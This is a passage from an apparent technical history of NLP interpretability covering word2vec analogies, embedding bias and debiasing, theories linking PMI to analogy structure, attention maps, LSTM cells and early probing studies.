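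In 2017 Anna Rogers, Aleksandr Drozd and Bofang Li tested a wider range of relations and found that success depended on how similar the missing word was to the words in the question. They concluded that vector offsets were a poor model of linguistic relations and a poor benchmark. In a 2020 paper, Malvina Nissim, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot reran well-known examples without discarding any words. According to Huber, some still worked, but many did not.

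The subtraction is still useful despite these results. In Church's figures, the word most similar to "king" among the top ten is "kings", at 0.71, so Linzen's shortcut would return "kings" rather than "queen". Subtracting "man" and adding "woman" reverses that order, because "kings" is closer to "man" than to "woman" and "queen" is closer to "woman". The difference between "woman" and "man" therefore carries information about gender, but it is too small to move "king" all the way to "queen", although "queen" still receives full credit on the test.

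### Problems with the questions

The scores also depended on which questions people asked. Church ran Google's vectors on the standard word2vec test and got 91 percent for comparatives such as "younger" and 90 percent for nationalities, but 35 percent for currencies and 29 percent for turning adjectives into adverbs. He also tried 190 questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, such as "audacious is to boldness as sanctimonious is to ?" (hypocrisy). The vectors got 1 percent right, and the correct word was among their top 20 answers only 10 percent of the time. Church's version was harder than the real exam, where students choose from five pairs, but the result shows how unusual the standard questions were.

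Church also found a flaw in how the word2vec team had built the test. They had made thousands of questions by combining a short list of word pairs, so every word appeared in at least two positions. A program could search only the 905 words in the test and ignore the rest of the 300,000-word vocabulary. The third word of a question also narrowed the choice. If it was "Argentina", the answer could only be "Argentinean" or "peso", and in 85 percent of cases the third word alone determined the answer. Church wrote a program that exploited these patterns and scored 98.7 percent. He warned against drawing conclusions from this test alone, though he did not accuse anyone of exploiting it.

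Even for the "king" question, the answers below the first were less impressive. By Church's count, only two of the ten, "queen" and "princess", were both female and singular, though he labelled "queen consort" as male, so three would be fairer. Gregory Finley and colleagues found in 2017 that the method worked well for some kinds of relation and badly for others, with relations between word meanings among the worst. Huber points out that male–female pairs, which the most famous analogy uses, were a notable exception.

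### Social bias in word vectors

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used the analogy method to look for stereotypes. The title of their paper comes from an analogy they found in Google's news vectors, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker." They had a program search for pairs of words whose vectors were close together and whose difference pointed in nearly the same direction as "she" minus "he". Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 best pairs. At least half of the workers considered 29 of the pairs stereotyped, while for 72 pairs at least half considered the gender difference appropriate, as it is for "queen" and "king".

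Nissim and colleagues replied that the method forces a difference to appear. When asked "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", a search that excludes the words in the question cannot return "doctor", which is the answer they got when they allowed those words. Bolukbasi's search for pairs had a similar restriction, since a pair made of the same word twice has no difference to compare. Nissim and colleagues agreed that word vectors contain human biases, but argued that analogies measure them badly and may exaggerate some while hiding others.

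Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They took the differences between ten pairs such as "she" and "he", and used principal component analysis to find the main direction g that these differences shared. They then removed this direction from every word that should be neutral:

x′ = x − (x · g)g

If g is (1, 0) and the vector for "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), the new vector is (0, 0.8). After this change and a further adjustment to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", the share of analogies that crowd workers judged stereotyped fell from 19 to 6 percent. This came close to a causal test, but the researchers measured the effect mainly on the vectors, not on a language model's output.

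Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that much of the information about gender remained after the correction, so a single direction had not held all of it. They took the 500 words most biased towards each gender in the original vectors and used a program to sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the original bias for 99.9 percent of the words before the correction and for 92.5 percent after it. "Nurse" no longer pointed towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other stereotypically female words.

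Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan avoided analogies altogether. In *Science* in April 2017, two months before the transformer paper, they adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with cosine similarity. For a word w and two sets of words, A and B, they computed

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

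If a flower's name has an average similarity of 0.30 to pleasant words and 0.20 to unpleasant ones, its score is 0.10. The test subtracts the average score of one group of words, such as insects, from that of another, such as flowers, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores. In vectors trained on 840 billion words and symbols from the web, flowers scored 1.50 standard deviations higher than insects, and European American names scored 1.41 higher than African American names. The test involves no search, so the objection about discarded words does not apply to it.

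In the same study, the gender associations of 50 occupations had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation, according to American employment statistics. The vectors therefore reflected facts about who does which job as well as attitudes, and the measurement alone cannot separate the two.

Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst argued mathematically in 2019 that this test systematically overestimates bias. They also defended Bolukbasi's correction, proving that under certain conditions it is equivalent to training on unbiased text. Using their own measure, they found that skip-gram did not on average make words more gendered than they were in the training text, but that it did so for words people already associate with a gender stereotype.

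## Why word vectors have this structure, 2014 to 2026

The analogies in word vectors could come from the neural networks or from their training text. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, found the same analogies in vectors they made by counting which words appear near each other. Each number in such a vector stands for one nearby word, so the vector for "king" has a high number for "throne" and zeros for the many words that never appear near "king". Making these vectors requires no neural network, so the analogies must already be in the text.

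### What skip-gram computes

Word2vec never builds a table of counts, so it was unclear why its vectors had the same structure. Later in 2014, Levy and Goldberg wrote in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that very little was known about the quantity skip-gram optimises, and they set out to identify it.

Skip-gram with negative sampling learns to tell real pairs of neighbouring words from random pairs. Take a central word w and a neighbour c, and let x be the dot product of their vectors, v_w · u_c. Suppose the pair occurs R times in the text and would occur E times by chance. (E is the number of pairs with w as the central word, times the number with c as the neighbour, divided by the number of all pairs.) The program draws k random neighbours for each real one, so it also produces the pair w and c at random about kE times. The part of the training objective that involves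 this pair is

R log σ(x) + kE log σ(−x)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to x is zero, which gives

R σ(−x) = kE σ(x)

Dividing σ(x) by σ(−x) gives eˣ, so eˣ = R/(kE), and therefore

x = log(R/E) − log k

The term log(R/E) is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words. It is the logarithm of how often they occur together divided by how often chance predicts they would.

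In an invented example, "ski" and "snow" occur together 40 times when 2 would be expected by chance, so their PMI is ln 20, or about 3.0. With k = 5, the program also produces the pair 10 times at random. The best dot product is ln 20 − ln 5 = ln 4, or about 1.39, and σ(1.39) is 0.8, which is the right probability because 40 of the 50 pairs are real.

The dot products form a table with a row for each word and a column for each neighbour. This table is the product of the matrix of word vectors and the matrix of neighbour vectors, so skip-gram in effect factorises a table of PMI − log k, much as latent semantic analysis factorises a table of words and documents. Levy and Goldberg derived this result a year after word2vec and three years before the transformer. Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks had introduced PMI to language processing in 1990, and researchers already used it to measure word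 similarity.

The proof assumes that every dot product can freely take its best value, which requires very long vectors. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia text had a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so the table had about 36 billion entries. When they trained skip-gram with k = 5, the objective was 36 percent from its best possible value with 500 numbers per word and 7 percent from it with 1,000. Vectors of ordinary length therefore only approximate the table, and the proof does not determine which approximation they learn.

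Levy and Goldberg also factorised a table of this kind directly, using singular value decomposition. They replaced all negative entries with zero, because many pairs of words never occur together and so have a PMI of minus infinity. The resulting short vectors were at least as good as skip-gram's at judging word similarity but worse at analogies. Levy and Goldberg suspected that skip-gram did better at analogies because it gives more weight to frequent pairs, while the decomposition weights all entries equally. The table's uncompressed rows did better than skip-gram on one of two analogy tests.

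### GloVe and the ratio argument

Knowing that word2vec approximates a PMI table does not explain why the table contains analogies. Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning suggested a reason in 2014, when they introduced GloVe, another program for learning word vectors. GloVe starts from X, the number of times two words occur together, and looks for vectors that satisfy

v_w · u_c = log X − b_w − b_c

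The program also learns the two numbers b, one for each word. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) notes that this again amounts to factorising a table, this time of the logarithms of counts. If each b equalled the logarithm of its word's frequency, the right side would be PMI plus a constant.

The argument about analogies concerns ratios of probabilities. The numbers below are invented, and each is the probability of finding the word on the left near the word at the top.

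| Nearby word | king | queen | Ratio | man | woman | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| throne | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| beard | 0.006 | 0.001 | 6 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 6 |
| gown | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.25 |

According to Pennington and colleagues, "king is to queen as man is to woman" holds when, for every word in the vocabulary, the ratio of its probability near "king" to its probability near "queen" matches the same ratio for "man" and "woman". "Beard" is more likely near "king" than near "queen", and more likely near "man" than near "woman" by the same factor. "Throne" is 40 times more likely near "king" than near "man", but it is equally likely near "king" and "queen", and equally likely near "man" and "woman", so both ratios are 1.

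If the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, matching ratios lead directly to the analogy. For any nearby word c,

(king − queen) · u_c = log p(c | king) − log p(c | queen)

because log k and the overall frequency of c cancel. For "beard" the result is ln 6, or 1.79, and man − woman gives the same number. If this is true of every c, the two differences have the same dot product with every neighbour vector. As long as the neighbour vectors point in enough different directions, the differences must then be the same vector:

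king − queen = man − woman

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, called the ratio conjecture sensible but noted that it had been proposed without a derivation or data. They proved it for skip-gram, assuming the vectors reproduce the table without error. The proof does not explain why the ratios in real text should match.

### Random walks and paraphrases

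In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues tried to explain this structure with a model of how people produce text. In their model, a point that represents the current topic drifts slowly across a sphere, and each word is more likely to appear when its vector points towards the topic. Words with similar vectors tend to appear when the topic is near the same point, so they often occur together. Arora and colleagues showed that, under this model, the PMI of two words is proportional to the dot product of their vectors, and that analogies can hold when the ratios match only approximately.

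The derivation assumes that every word has a vector before anyone trains a network, and that these vectors spread evenly in all directions. David Mimno and Laure Thompson found in 2017 that skip-gram vectors generally do not spread evenly.

Alex Gittens, Dimitris Achlioptas and Michael Mahoney took a different approach in 2017, based on paraphrase. They defined a word as a paraphrase of a set of words if the words likely to appear near it are the same as those likely to appear near the whole set. For example, "king" might paraphrase "man" and "royal". They showed that the vector for a paraphrase is the sum of the vectors in the set, but only if all words are equally common. They acknowledged that this assumption was unrealistic, since in real text a few words are very common and most are rare.

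Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales removed this assumption in 2019. Suppose the set "king" and "woman" has the same likely neighbours as the set "man" and "queen". By Bayes' rule, for a neighbour c,

log [p(c | king, woman) / p(c)] = PMI(king, c) + PMI(woman, c) + error

The error is zero if "king" and "woman" occur independently, both in the text as a whole and near c. The same equation applies to "man" and "queen". If the errors are small or cancel, the sums of the two pairs of PMI rows are about equal, so king + woman ≈ man + queen. *InfiniteWalk* (2020), a paper on learning vectors for networks, describes this line of work as avoiding the strong assumptions of the earlier models. Ethayarajh and colleagues objected that Allen and Hospedales had given no systematic evidence that the relation between paraphrases and analogies holds in practice.

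Ethayarajh and colleagues looked for a condition that anyone could check by counting. They defined csPMI as the PMI of two words plus the logarithm of the probability that they occur together. Under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as csPMI rises. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so csPMI must be the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman", and the same for "king" and "man" as for "queen" and "woman". If the four word vectors also lie in one plane, which anyone can check from the same counts, the analogy holds exactly.

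This theorem also requires the vectors to reproduce the table without error. It assumes that a word's neighbour vector is a scaled copy of its main vector, and that every word in the analogy is equally likely to reappear near itself. On Wikipedia, the researchers found a correlation of 0.825 between how common a word is and how often it occurs near itself, which only roughly supports the last assumption. They argued that analogies still work in practice despite some error because the test accepts the nearest word and most of its questions use frequent words. The theorem gives the conditions for an analogy but does not explain why "king" and "queen" meet them.

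### Words as lists of attributes

In 2025, twelve years after the first publication on word analogies, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues still described the theoretical origin of these analogies as unclear in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They wanted to explain several known facts together. Analogies improve and then level off as the vectors gain dimensions. They also work better with PMI, which is the logarithm of R/E, than with R/E itself. And Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos had found in 2020 that analogies still work after one removes every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", from the training text.

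Korchinski and colleagues model each word as a list of attributes, such as royal or not royal, each with the value +1 or −1. They took the idea from psychologists who describe concepts as lists of features, and they cite Rumelhart and Abrahamson's 1973 paper on human analogies. Their main assumption is that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, an attribute makes two words occur together 1 + s times as often as expected by chance if they agree on it, and 1 − s times as often if they differ. The strength s lies between 0 and 1 and can vary by attribute. The ratio R/E for two words is the product of these factors over all attributes.

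With the two attributes royal and feminine, there are four words:

| Word | Royal (r) | Feminine (f) |
|---|---|---|
| king | +1 | −1 |
| queen | +1 | +1 |
| man | −1 | −1 |
| woman | −1 | +1 |

Suppose s is 0.6 for royal and 0.2 for feminine. The factors for royal are then 1.6 and 0.4, and those for feminine are 1.2 and 0.8.

| Pair | Royal factor | Feminine factor | R/E | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
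| king, king | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.92 | 0.65 |
| king, queen | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| king, man | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.48 | −0.73 |
| king, woman | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | −1.14 |

The logarithm turns the product of the factors into a sum. Going from agreement to disagreement on royal always lowers PMI by ln(1.6/0.4), or 1.39, which is 0.69 on either side of the midpoint. For feminine the drop is ln(1.2/0.8), or 0.41, which is 0.20 on either side. For words with attributes r, f and r′, f′, therefore,

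PMI = C + 0.69 rr′ + 0.20 ff′

where C is the same for every pair. A dot product can produce the last two terms if each word has the vector (√0.69 × r, √0.20 × f), which gives

- king = (0.83, −0.45)
- queen = (0.83, 0.45)
- man = (−0.83, −0.45)
- woman = (−0.83, 0.45)

The constant C adds a further number that is the same for all four words, so it does not affect the analogy. The arithmetic then gives

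king − man + woman = (0.83, 0.45) = queen

The result is exact for any number of attributes and any strengths, including when one value of an attribute is rarer than the other. The search would not need to exclude the words in the question, although it usually must with real vectors.

The example also shows why the logarithm helps. Without it, the table contains the product

(1 + 0.6rr′)(1 + 0.2ff′) = 1 + 0.6rr′ + 0.2ff′ + 0.12rr′ff′

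The last term requires each vector to include a number that depends on both attributes at once. This number is −0.35 for "king" and "woman" and 0.35 for "man" and "queen". For this number, king − man + woman gives −1.04, while "queen" has 0.35, and the nearest word to the resulting vector is now "king". Using Wikipedia text and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Korchinski and colleagues confirmed that vectors from the logarithm solved more analogies than vectors from the plain ratio.

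A vector with few numbers keeps only the strongest attributes. If the vectors above had one number each, they would keep only the attribute "royal", and "king" and "queen" would have identical vectors. Each additional number separates words by one more attribute.

To explain why analogies survive the removal of word pairs, Korchinski and colleagues used the eigenvectors of the table. An eigenvector is a pattern that gives each word one number, such as positive for feminine words and negative for masculine ones. Adding up all the patterns, each weighted by a number called its eigenvalue, reproduces the table. With ten attributes, the table has 1,024 words and about a million entries. Only 512 pairs of words differ only in gender, and they fill 1,024 entries, or 0.1 percent of the table. The eigenvalue of the gender pattern is proportional to the number of words, 1,024, while erasing those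 entries can change it by an amount proportional to at most √1,024, or 32. As the vocabulary grows, erasing such pairs can change a smaller share of the eigenvalue.

The pattern survives because nearly every word in the model carries some information about gender. Even if "king" and "queen" never occur together, "king" still occurs more often near other masculine words and "queen" near feminine ones. When Korchinski and colleagues erased the tested pairs from the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell very little. They also tested the model with 12 attributes, keeping a random 15 percent of the 4,096 possible words, which removes about 98 percent of the table, and adding random noise. Analogies still worked very well when the vectors had at least 12 numbers.

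Korchinski and colleagues assumed that attributes are independent. They did not derive this from anything more basic, so they left open why language should behave this way, even approximately. Under this assumption, the ratios in the GloVe argument match automatically, because changing "king" to "queen" changes the same factor as changing "man" to "woman". They called the model a great simplification and noted that it cannot handle words with several senses, such as "bank". It also leaves out hierarchies of attributes. Many words are neither masculine nor feminine, but adding a third, neutral value only slightly changed the structure needed for analogies.

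### The order of learning

Levy and Goldberg had left open which approximation of the PMI table word2vec learns when its vectors have few dimensions. Karkada, Simon and colleagues answered this for a simplified version of word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025). They replaced the training penalty with a polynomial that approximates it well when the dot products are small, and chose weights so that errors on all pairs of words count equally. They also gave each word the same vector for both of its roles.

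With these changes, the network factorises a slightly different table. If a pair of words occurs together ρ = R/E times as often as chance predicts, its entry is

M = 2(ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1)

| ρ | PMI | M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 1.81 |

The two measures nearly agree when ρ is close to 1. They differ most for pairs of words that rarely or never occur together, where PMI becomes very negative but M never falls below −2. Factorising the PMI table directly uses most of the vectors' capacity on these pairs.

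Karkada and colleagues compared five methods on two billion words of Wikipedia, with 200 numbers per word:

| Method | Analogies correct |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1% |
| Direct factorisation of M | 66.3% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI, negative entries set to zero | 50.6% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4% |

Factorising M weights every entry equally and still comes within two percentage points of word2vec. This suggests that Levy and Goldberg's poor analogy scores from direct factorisation were due more to the table they used than to equal weighting.

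The simplified version also allowed Karkada and colleagues to calculate how the vectors change during training. If training starts from very small random vectors, the network learns the eigenvectors of M one at a time, in order of their eigenvalues. A pattern with eigenvalue λ that starts with a small strength ε takes a time of about

(1/λ) ln(λ/ε)

to appear. If ε is 0.0001, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 10 takes about 1.2 units of time, and a pattern with an eigenvalue of 1 takes about 9.2. The penalty therefore falls in steps, and each step adds one direction to the space of word vectors. In word2vec itself the patterns mix a little, but the researchers found a similar sequence.

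To interpret the patterns, they listed the words closest to each one. The strongest pattern had names such as "Jones" and "Scott" and reflected biographies. The second had "government" and "council", and the third had geographic words such as "located" and "adjacent". The eleventh was related to war, but by the hundredth the words had nothing obvious in common.

The difference vectors for relations such as the one between "went" and "going" combined a few strong patterns, many of them to do with history or change over time, with noise from many others. As the number of learned patterns grew, the shared signal first became clearer and was then partly lost in the noise. These findings describe trained vectors, whereas the order of learning was derived mathematically. The derivation assumes very small starting vectors and smooth training on the whole text at once, and one step for random starting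 vectors still lacks a rigorous proof. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies similar mathematics to networks that predict the next word, and again identifies concepts with the main patterns in the statistics of the training text.

### Months, years and maps

Many concepts have more than two values. The months, for example, form a cycle, and by 2025 researchers had found them arranged in a circle inside large language models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found the same circle in simple word vectors and derived it from how often pairs of words occur together.

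They started from a symmetry in the text. How often two months occur together, compared with chance, depends mainly on the interval between them, so April and June behave like September and November. In a table of the twelve months, each row is then the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves that complete a whole number of cycles per year. If month m has the angle θ = 2πm/12, its vector is

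(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

As m runs from 1 to 12, the first two numbers trace a circle. The later numbers add ripples, whose size depends on how quickly the association between months falls with distance. In Wikipedia text it falls roughly exponentially, which makes the circle the most prominent shape. For example, if it fell by a factor of *e* every three months, the formula for many evenly spaced points would make a₂ about 0.56 times as large as a₁, and a₃ about 0.39 times as large.

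Historical years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples. For places, the symmetry makes co-occurrence depend on distance. The 48 contiguous American states are too unevenly spaced for an exact formula, so Karkada and colleagues computed their patterns numerically. The strongest patterns varied slowly across the map, so a linear probe can easily recover a state's position. The predictions agreed well with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with the hidden states of a large language model.

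Karkada and colleagues then took a table of how often 25,000 words occur near each other in Wikipedia and erased every co-occurrence of two months. Vectors of 1,000 numbers computed from the edited table still placed the months in a circle in the right order. They left out "May", which is also a common verb. As with analogies, the explanation is that other words carry the information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Because the experiment changed the statistics of the text and not a trained network, it tests where the circle comes from but not whether a language model uses it.

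The researchers assumed the symmetry and checked it against Wikipedia, but did not derive it. Their proofs apply only to word vectors, not to hidden states. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, a language model's hidden states for the months become more circular from layer to layer, and the theory does not explain how.

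## Recurrent networks and the first attention maps, 2014 to 2017

The derivations for word vectors do not cover hidden states, which change with context. Before Google introduced the transformer in June 2017, most neural translation systems and language models computed their hidden states with recurrent networks, which take in one word or character at a time. Researchers studied these networks by plotting the activity of single units, counting grammatical errors and training probes. They did most of this work to understand the networks, but attention maps came from an effort to improve translation, and researchers found the best-known single unit during a project on classifying product reviews.

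### Attention in translation

Early neural translation systems joined two recurrent networks. An encoder compressed the source sentence into one vector, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector, word by word. The vector had a fixed length, such as 1,000 numbers, whether the sentence had five words or fifty. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this fixed length was why such systems did badly on long sentences.

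Their system keeps a hidden state hⱼ for every source word j. One recurrent network goes through the sentence forwards and another goes through it backwards, and hⱼ joins their results for that word. Before the decoder produces word i of the translation, a small feed-forward network, a, compares the decoder's last state sᵢ₋₁ with each hⱼ and gives a score:

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the decoder receives the weighted sum of the hidden states. The transformer later replaced the scoring network a with a dot product of queries and keys, but kept the softmax and the weighted sum.

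Bahdanau and colleagues trained translation systems with and without attention on 348 million words of English and French text. On the test set, the system with attention scored 26.75 BLEU and the one without it scored 17.82. Without attention, scores fell steeply as sentences grew longer, while with attention they held steady even at 50 words or more. In one long sentence, the system without attention translated "based on his status as a health care worker" into French that meant "based on his state of health". Moses, an established system that translated phrase by phrase, scored higher than both, at 33.30. On sentences without unknown words, a version with attention that had trained for longer scored 36.15, compared with 35.63 for Moses.

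The system computes a weight for every pair of source and target words in order to translate at all, so anyone can print the weights as a grid. Here is part of such a grid, with invented weights:

| | European | Economic | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| zone | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| économique | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| européenne | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The largest weight in each row falls on the matching English word, even though French reverses the order. Bahdanau and colleagues found this pattern for the same phrase in a real sentence. Elsewhere the strong weights lay mostly along the diagonal, because English and French mostly use the same word order. When the system translated "the man" as "l'homme", the weights for "l'" covered both English words, which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the word after it.

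Bahdanau and colleagues gave the system no word alignments. They had designed it to search the source sentence for relevant words, so they had reason to expect something like an alignment, but their aim was better translation and the maps were a by-product. They published four maps and judged them by eye, so the evidence was descriptive. Each hⱼ also carries information about the whole sentence, though mostly about the words near j, so a high weight on "Area" does not prove that the decoder used only that word. The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's output came later, mostly after the transformer appeared.

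Such pictures soon became common. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) lists several online tools for drawing them, including one for translation networks with attention.

### Cells that track quotes and line length

Many recurrent networks of this period were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design from 1997. An LSTM has memory cells, each of which holds one number c and updates it at every step:

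cₜ = f cₜ₋₁ + i g

At each step, the network computes f, i and g from the current input and its previous hidden state. The gate f controls how much of its old value the cell keeps, and the gate i controls how much of the new value g it adds. Both gates lie between 0 and 1.

A cell could use this rule to track whether the text is inside a quotation. At the opening mark, f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1 set the cell to 1. At each letter inside the quotation, f = 1 and i = 0 keep it at 1, however long the quotation is. At the closing mark, f = 0, i = 1 and g = −1 set it to −1. Because the gates act on each cell separately, a single cell can represent a feature by itself.

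In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) noted that it is easy to choose weights by hand that make a memory cell track whether the text is inside a quotation. They wanted to know whether training on real text would produce such cells. They trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and in source code from the Linux operating system (6.2 million characters), then coloured the text according to the value of each cell.

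One cell's activation started high at the beginning of a line and fell slowly with each character until the line ended. Another cell switched on inside quotation marks. In the network trained on code, some cells responded to comments or to the depth of indentation. The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters in one example, even though training passed errors back through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that such cells first develop on short quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

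Karpathy and colleagues set out to find such cells and found them, using methods that Barez and colleagues describe as largely manual. To connect the cells with the network's predictions, they compared their LSTM with an n-gram model that used the last 20 characters. The LSTM was much better at predicting line breaks, which came about every 70 characters in the novel. It was also better at predicting the brace that closes a block of code, especially when the opening brace was more than 20 characters back. A line-length cell would help with line breaks, but the researchers did not alter the cell to see whether those predictions got worse.

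Karpathy and colleagues also found that the networks had not learned to reuse a name that had just appeared. In "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him", an LSTM that failed to predict the letters of the first "Mary" almost always failed on the second as well. They proposed letting the network attend to recent text while predicting. Induction heads in transformers later turned out to do this kind of copying. A network with 26 times as many parameters made about 44,000 fewer errors on the test text, but a model using at most nine characters could also have avoided 81 percent of the errors it avoided. They took this as some evidence that progress might need new designs and not just larger networks.

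### Negation and saliency

In the same month, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) independently examined how recurrent networks combine the meanings of words in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. Most of their networks learned from film reviews that people had labelled as positive or negative, so they were not language models.

In plots of the networks' vectors for short phrases, "not bad" lay among the negative words, along with "not good" and "not nice". The networks had therefore not learned simply to reverse a word's sentiment after "not". Adding "but it is too long" to "I like the movie" moved the sentence's vector towards the negative region, while adding a concession to "I hate the movie" hardly moved that sentence's vector. Linguists had already described this asymmetry between positive and negative words in English.

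Li and colleagues also borrowed a method from image recognition for measuring how much each input matters. If S is the network's score for a class and e is one number in a word's vector, the saliency of e is

|∂S/∂e|

A word's saliency is the rate at which the score changes when the word's embedding, e, changes slightly. In "I hate the movie", the saliency was highest for "hate". In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", only the second clause had high saliency in a simple recurrent network, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. It classified the second clause alone as positive, so it must have used the first clause in the full sentence.

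Li and colleagues suggested that derivatives are too rough a measure when a network is highly nonlinear. Suppose the score is tanh(3e), which flattens out near 1. At e = 1 the saliency is only 0.03, but setting e to zero would lower the score from 0.995 to 0.

### Subject–verb agreement

In the 1990s, Elman studied how recurrent networks keep track of whether a subject is singular or plural, using sentences from a small artificial language. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) studied the same question using real text. They collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with present-tense verbs and used 90 percent of them for testing, to have enough examples of rare constructions.

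In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". Psychologists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor, because people sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake. A network that always makes the verb agree with the most recent noun will get this sentence wrong, but it will get most sentences right because they have no attractor.

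Linzen and colleagues trained small LSTMs, with 50 hidden units each, on different tasks and then tested how often they chose the wrong number for the verb, or misjudged the sentence:

| Training task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Choose between the singular and plural forms of a given verb | 0.80% |
| Choose singular or plural from the preceding words | 0.83% |
| Judge whether a whole sentence is grammatical | 2.5% |
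| Choose singular or plural from the preceding common nouns alone | 4.2% |
| Predict the next word | 6.78% |

For the first task in the table, the network also received the verb and chose between its two forms, such as "writes" and "write". The last network was an ordinary language model, and its answer was the form it assigned the higher probability. It did worse than a network that received only the nouns but had been trained specifically on the verb's number.

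The differences grew on harder sentences. With four attractors between subject and verb, the network trained to choose singular or plural was wrong 17.6 percent of the time, while the language model did worse than chance. Linzen and colleagues also tested one of the best language models of the time, an LSTM from Google with 1.04 billion parameters. A single attractor raised its error rate to 28.5 percent, compared with 32.6 percent for their own small language model on the same sentences. They concluded that the LSTMs of 2016 could learn agreement when trained specifically to do so, but did not learn it well enough from predicting the next word.

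Linzen and colleagues also examined the network they had trained to choose singular or plural. Its input was whole words, so it had no access to the letter "s" at the end of a plural, yet the main direction of variation among its noun vectors separated singular from plural almost perfectly. One hidden unit followed the number of the subject in phrases like "the toys of the boy". In "the toys that the boy", where the next verb belongs to "boy", the same unit reset at "that" and switched to the second noun. In longer clauses the unit gradually stopped following the correct noun, and the network's predictions became wrong too. Linzen and colleagues did not change the unit to test whether it caused the errors.

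### The first probes of sentences and translations

In 2016, a year after the first probes of word vectors, researchers turned to the vectors that recurrent networks compute for whole sentences. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether a probe could recover a sentence's length, words and word order from its vector. They compared vectors from an LSTM trained to compress and reproduce sentences with averages of the word2vec vectors for each sentence's words.

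The length probe sorted sentences into eight length ranges, and always choosing the most common range would have been right 20 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 82 to 87 percent with larger LSTM vectors and, to the researchers' surprise, 45 to 65 percent with averaged word vectors. Replacing every word with a random one barely lowered the accuracy with averages, so the probe was not relying on words typical of long sentences. Averages carry information about sentence length because they get shorter as words are added. If word vectors have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the average of n of them has a length of about 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four words and 0.2 for 25.

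The word-order probe received the sentence vector and the vectors of two words, and predicted which word came first. It was right up to 91 percent of the time with LSTM vectors and 70 percent with averaged word vectors, even though averaging discards word order. Adi and colleagues therefore removed the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two words. Accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points from the result with averages, because some words usually come before others in English. It fell much further from the LSTM result, so the LSTM vectors did encode order. Later critics of probing built on comparisons of this kind.

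*Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (Shi, Padhi and Knight, 2016) examined whether a translation encoder learns the source language's grammar as a by-product. It proposed two methods for detecting local and global syntax, and used them to identify which kinds of structure the encoder had learned and which were missing. A follow-up, *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020), compared translation encoders with a conventional parser. The parser was less accurate overall but often did well on sentences where the recurrent networks did badly, which suggests that the networks' design limits the syntax they can learn.

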